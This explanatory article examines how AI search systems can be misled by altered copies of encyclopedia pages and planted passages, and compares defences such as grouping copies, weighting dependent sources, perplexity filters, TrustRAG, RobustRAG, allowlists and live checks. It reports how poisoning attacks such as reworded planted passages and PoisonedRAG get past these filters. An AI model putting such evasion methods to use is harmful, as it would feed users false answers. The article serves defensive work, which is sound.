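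Wu suggests having a model read each source separately and record its answer, the reason for it, the source's likely reliability and where the source came from. A fixed calculation then combines these records into an answer, or returns none if the evidence is too weak. A model that receives all the pages at once usually gives an answer however weak the evidence is. Wu worked through an example of the calculation but did not use it in the tested system. The example assumes that the pages are independent, so a system has to find the copies before it can use the calculation.

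### Grouping before choosing

Retrieval software often removes near-duplicates so that the model doesn't receive the same text several times. It typically keeps the version that ranks highest in the search results. But the five dam articles match the question almost equally well, so their order is close to arbitrary. If an altered copy comes first, the software will discard the original as a duplicate, along with the only evidence that the pages disagree.

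Removing only exact duplicates is safer but leaves the conflict unresolved. If the three altered copies are identical, it would reduce the five pages to one with 84 and one with 94. How much text it removes depends on the collection. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports redundancy of 0.16% in clean academic text, 24.03% in a constructed set of business documents and 80.34% in long conversations.

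The system should therefore group the copies and compare them before choosing one to pass to the model. Doing this for five or ten pages takes very little computing. In the dam example, the comparison would show that the articles differ in one number, and the system could prefer Wikipedia's version or look up the article's history.

Many systems store short passages rather than whole pages, which makes copied pages harder to detect. The system should store each passage with its web address and, if possible, the revision it came from. Otherwise, it may have two sentences that give different water levels, for example, and no way to tell that one page was copied from the other.

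### Recognising a common source

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no system can always tell from reports alone whether they are independent. Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The reports may look the same whether or not they are independent, but the answer has a 70% chance of being right if one is a copy of the other and about an 84% chance if they are independent.

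Bara also tested a program meant to count sources by comparing text. A small Anthropic model read memos about invented companies and estimated each company's revenue. For each company, the program then grouped four reports by how similar their explanations were. Changing only the wording of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while changing the real number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.040, a difference small enough to be chance.

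This test was deliberately artificial, with explanations that came from fixed templates and contained nothing specific about the memos. Close similarity between long encyclopedia articles is much stronger evidence of a common source, because two people writing separately about a dam won't produce 599 identical words in the same order. Shared mistakes, such as the "Commissioned on 1996" that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia, are also good evidence.

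A lack of similarity is much weaker evidence of independence, because anyone can have a language model reword a text. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) measured how well filters catch groups of six planted passages that support the same wrong answer. In some groups the passages had almost identical wording, and in others they made the same claim in different words.

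| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Genuine pairs on one topic wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not given |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The embedding filter can catch most reworded groups, but only by flagging more genuine passages that happen to cover the same topic.

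The reworded passages also did more harm. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, six planted passages along with two that supported the correct answer and two others. The model gave the planted answer to 4.0% of questions when the planted passages were near-identical and 22.8% when they were reworded. The near-identical passages still did some harm, as the model answered only 16.4% of questions correctly when it received them. It mostly declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer.

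Lee and Kim's passages were new text written to support a false answer, not altered copies, but the same weakness would let a thoroughly reworded dam article pass as a separate source. Bara recommends combining sources cautiously when nobody knows how they are related. For example, a system could give little extra weight to an unfamiliar site unless the page shows where its figure came from.

### How much weight a group should get

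Once a system has grouped the pages, it can reduce the weight of each one. Wu proposes multiplying the evidence from each page in a group of *m* by

1 / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)],

where ρ is the correlation between the pages' errors. Bara shows that this discount is exactly right if the reports are equally reliable and equally correlated and their errors follow a normal distribution. It is the formula for dependent sources again, expressed as a weight per report.

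If the five dam articles count as pure copies, ρ is 1 and each page gets a weight of one-fifth. Suppose the search also finds the operator's safety report, which gives 84 metres and counts as a full source. Three pages then support 84 metres and three support 94, but the discount gives 84 a total weight of 1.4 and 94 a total of 0.6.

The discount helps here only because there is an outside source, the safety report. Without that report, 84 would have a weight of 0.4 and 94 would still have 0.6. The discount stops a family of copies from overwhelming other sources, but it doesn't help identify which copy is right.

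In Bara's experiment, allowing for common sources made a large difference. A model read the same memo up to 32 times, and a program combined its estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. When the program treated the estimates as independent, the range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one estimate but only 26.3% with 32. When the program allowed for the common source, the range contained it between 85.0% and 94.0% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, both methods produced ranges that contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time, so allowing for common sources did no harm when the sources were separate.

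The remaining shortfall arose mostly because the model tended to repeat its own reading mistakes. Correcting for this as well brought the figure to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Having one model read a page several times, or read several copies of it, is therefore a weaker check than it appears.

*Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for robots that work alongside people. The software groups a robot's readings by recorded origin, such as the camera that took the picture. For each option, it takes the lowest support that any reading in the group gives it, then adds these values across groups. Increasing the copies of each reading from one to eight changed none of the 720 responses per model.

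In the dam example, this rule would cancel out a group whose members gave different figures. The altered copies give no support to 84 and the original gives none to 94, so the group's lowest support for either figure is zero. The system would answer 84 if it had the safety report, and would otherwise have no basis for an answer. The rule is cautious, but it would let a single altered copy cancel out the original and all its mirrors. The system should therefore check the original before it lets a copy cancel it out.

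The rule also joins groups that share any recorded origin. If a news article drew on both the encyclopedia and the safety report, the article would link the two into one group, and the system would no longer count the safety report separately.

### Telling a model to count each source once

The easiest defence is to tell the model in the prompt to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues measured the effect of such an instruction in 2,976 invented cases. Each case had a hidden yes-or-no answer and six reports, three from each of two sources. The researchers told the models which reports shared a source and how strongly those reports depended on one another.

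The models gave the probability that the answer was yes, with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The researchers scored each estimate by its squared distance from the correct probability, which they could calculate. In the table, a positive number means the instruction reduced the average error.

| Model | Independent reports | Pure copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | 0.000 |
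| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | +0.003 |

Opus and Sol didn't need the instruction, but they followed it faithfully, which made them discard good evidence when the reports were independent. If three independent reports agree and each is right 65% of the time, their answer has about an 86% chance of being right, assuming even odds beforehand. Counting only one report leaves that chance at 65%. An average squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

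Haiku gave copies too much weight, so the instruction helped it when the reports were pure copies. At intermediate levels of dependence, the effect was a loss of 0.007 at a correlation of 0.3 and a gain of 0.010 at 0.6. Luna initially gave the reports too little weight. It rarely followed the instruction exactly, but its answers to the independent cases still improved.

Mirrors are nearly pure copies. If a system has already identified several pages as mirrors, telling the model to count them as one source should do almost no harm to a strong model and may help a weaker one. Applying the same instruction to every page from one publisher would be a mistake, because two journalists at the same newspaper may have measured or checked something separately.

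A gentler note told the models that copies add nothing but that different original reports from one source may add something. It did less harm but also helped less. Across the four models, it never increased the error by more than 0.0002, and it reduced Haiku's error on pure copies by only 0.003.

The experiment did not test a group that contains both the original and an altered copy. Its pure copies always agreed with one another, whereas the dam articles give two different figures. Telling the model to use the earliest report would produce 84 only if the system knew which page was really the earliest, and a site's owner can put any date on an article. A group vote would be worse, because the three altered copies would outnumber the other two pages. Shao and colleagues calculated that a group vote causes less error than using the earliest report, but in their cases the disagreements within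 a source were random mistakes.

Real searches also give a model less information. In a further test, the researchers described the dependence in words but withheld the exact figures. Opus matched the fully informed answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 when they had the figures. Developers can also train a model to ignore repetition, as Schuster and colleagues did, but the model still needs a way to choose between 84 and 94.

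### Why perplexity filters miss copied text

Some retrieval systems discard text with unusually high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. This filter can catch planted passages that contain strings of odd words. But the altered dam article has almost the same perplexity as the original, so any threshold that removes one will almost certainly remove the other.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested this kind of filter on fluent planted documents that a language model had written to make answers vague. They used a standard measure, the chance that a random planted document has higher perplexity than a random genuine one, on which guessing would score 0.5. The result was 0.548 on general questions and 0.760 on questions that combined several facts. On financial questions it was 0.197, so the planted text was usually easier to predict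 than the genuine text.

Lee and Kim tried the reverse rule, flagging text with a perplexity below 100 under GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. This caught 95.7% of the near-identical groups and 99.0% of the reworded ones. But they gave no false alarm rate, and well-edited encyclopedia text is also easy to predict. The rule might help find machine-written passages among messy web pages, but it could not separate the original dam article from a copy with one changed digit.

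### Clustering and voting

Other defences assess the retrieved documents as a group. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers seven defences and 13 attack methods. Two well-known defences, TrustRAG and RobustRAG, rely on assumptions that copies of a reference work can easily violate.

TrustRAG looks for documents whose embeddings form an unusually tight cluster, which may mean that one person planted them all. It also removes documents that conflict with what the model learned in training. But an original and its mirrors also form a tight cluster, so TrustRAG might discard all five dam articles, including the two with the correct figure. The second check is unlikely to help, because few models will have learned the water level of an obscure dam.

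In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful text TrustRAG removes when nobody has planted anything. They used Llama 3.1 8B and two sets of questions: NeoQA, which is about invented events that a model can't remember, and HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia.

| Measure | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed by TrustRAG | 91.48% | 12.78% |
| Correct answers with ordinary retrieval | 29.13% | 49.10% |
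| Correct answers with TrustRAG | 5.79% | 43.70% |
| Correct answers without any documents | 3.28% | 37.20% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed so much of the retrieved text that the model did little better than it would have without retrieval. Adjusting the clustering threshold never raised accuracy above 12.62%. The paper mainly presents a new attack, so the researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in existing defences. But the tests without an attack don't depend on that new attack, and questions about obscure facts resemble NeoQA more than HotpotQA in how much the model needs the documents.

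RobustRAG combines answers from the retrieved documents in a way that limits the influence of any one document. It assumes that fewer than half of them are malicious, so it can tolerate two altered copies among five documents, or four among ten. Retrieving more documents won't restore a majority of unaltered documents if most of the additional ones are also altered.

Jung and colleagues violated this assumption by planting ten documents for each question. With RobustRAG in place, an existing attack called PoisonedRAG still made Llama give the planted answer to 52.9% of the HotpotQA questions. With TrustRAG, which uses clustering, the share was 8.2%, but the defence also removed genuine text.

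A majority of unaltered pages can also be misleading. If Wikipedia itself has the wrong figure, 18 mirrors will repeat the mistake and may outnumber the operator's safety report. Counting each lineage once avoids this but leaves the report and the encyclopedia tied. The system then has to decide which kind of source is more likely to have the dam's correct water level, which is probably the operator's report.

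### Allowlists, ratings and live checks

Three other defences rely on information outside the search results. An allowlist permits only chosen sites, source ratings give more weight to sites that reviewers trust, and a live check compares a page with the canonical source before the system answers.

| Defence | Cost | Delay for the user | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | People must choose and review the sites | Almost none | Only the sites on the list |
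| Source ratings | Reviewers must keep up with new sites and owners | Almost none | Only rated sites |
| Live check | The system must find and compare the original | At least one extra lookup | Works with an accessible original |

An allowlist suits a narrow subject. A hospital could restrict its assistant to a few drug handbooks and medical guidelines, and an altered copy on an unknown site would never reach the model. For general questions, an allowlist would also exclude the dam operator's small website unless somebody had added it. Nor does an allowlist protect against altered text on the listed sites. Ruwiki's assistant, for example, in effect has an allowlist containing only Ruwiki.

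Ratings are more flexible, since the system can still use an unrated site when nothing better is available. But many sites have no rating, including many of the sources that Wikipedia and Grokipedia cite. A rating also applies to a whole site, so a generally reliable site with one altered article would keep its good rating. If the search returned only the altered dam article, the system could warn that the site was unrated, but it couldn't supply the correct figure.

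A live check could catch an altered water level. If the page reads like an encyclopedia article, or the question concerns something an encyclopedia might cover, the system would fetch Wikipedia's article on the dam and compare the figures. Because the system looks up the subject directly, this works even if someone has reworded the copy so thoroughly that it shares no text with the original.

To keep the check from slowing down every answer, a developer can keep a regularly updated local copy of Wikipedia and consult the article's history only when the figures differ. Tracing a phrase through a long history can take minutes, so the system might tell the user that the figures conflict and leave the full search for later.

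Checking against a revision that has stood for a day is sometimes better than checking against the most recent one. A vandal might have changed 84 to 94 two minutes earlier, and a live check would then confirm the altered copy. Using the older revision would avoid most of the vandalism that editors eventually undo, but it would also delay genuine updates by a day, which could matter if the operator had just lowered the limit for safety reasons.

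Live checks don't help with every reference work. A publisher may charge for a drug handbook or forbid automated access. The canonical source may also be wrong. For a decision that affects safety, the system should consult the operator's own rules rather than rely on the encyclopedia, or tell the user to do so.

### What AI search products disclose

AI search products usually link to the pages they cite, so a user who receives the answer 94 can often find the page it came from. The links don't show which other pages the software fetched and discarded, or whether several cited pages copied the same article and so amount to one source.

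No major provider seems to have published a detailed account of how its product handles altered copies. Several AI companies get Wikipedia's articles directly from Wikimedia Enterprise, but this doesn't show that they check search results against those articles.

Providers could disclose more without revealing how they rank pages. They could publish how often their systems group copied pages and check them against an original, and how often those checks find a conflict. They could also mark which of an answer's links lead to copies of the same text. Users would then see that the three links for the dam count as one source, and would have a reason to open the original.
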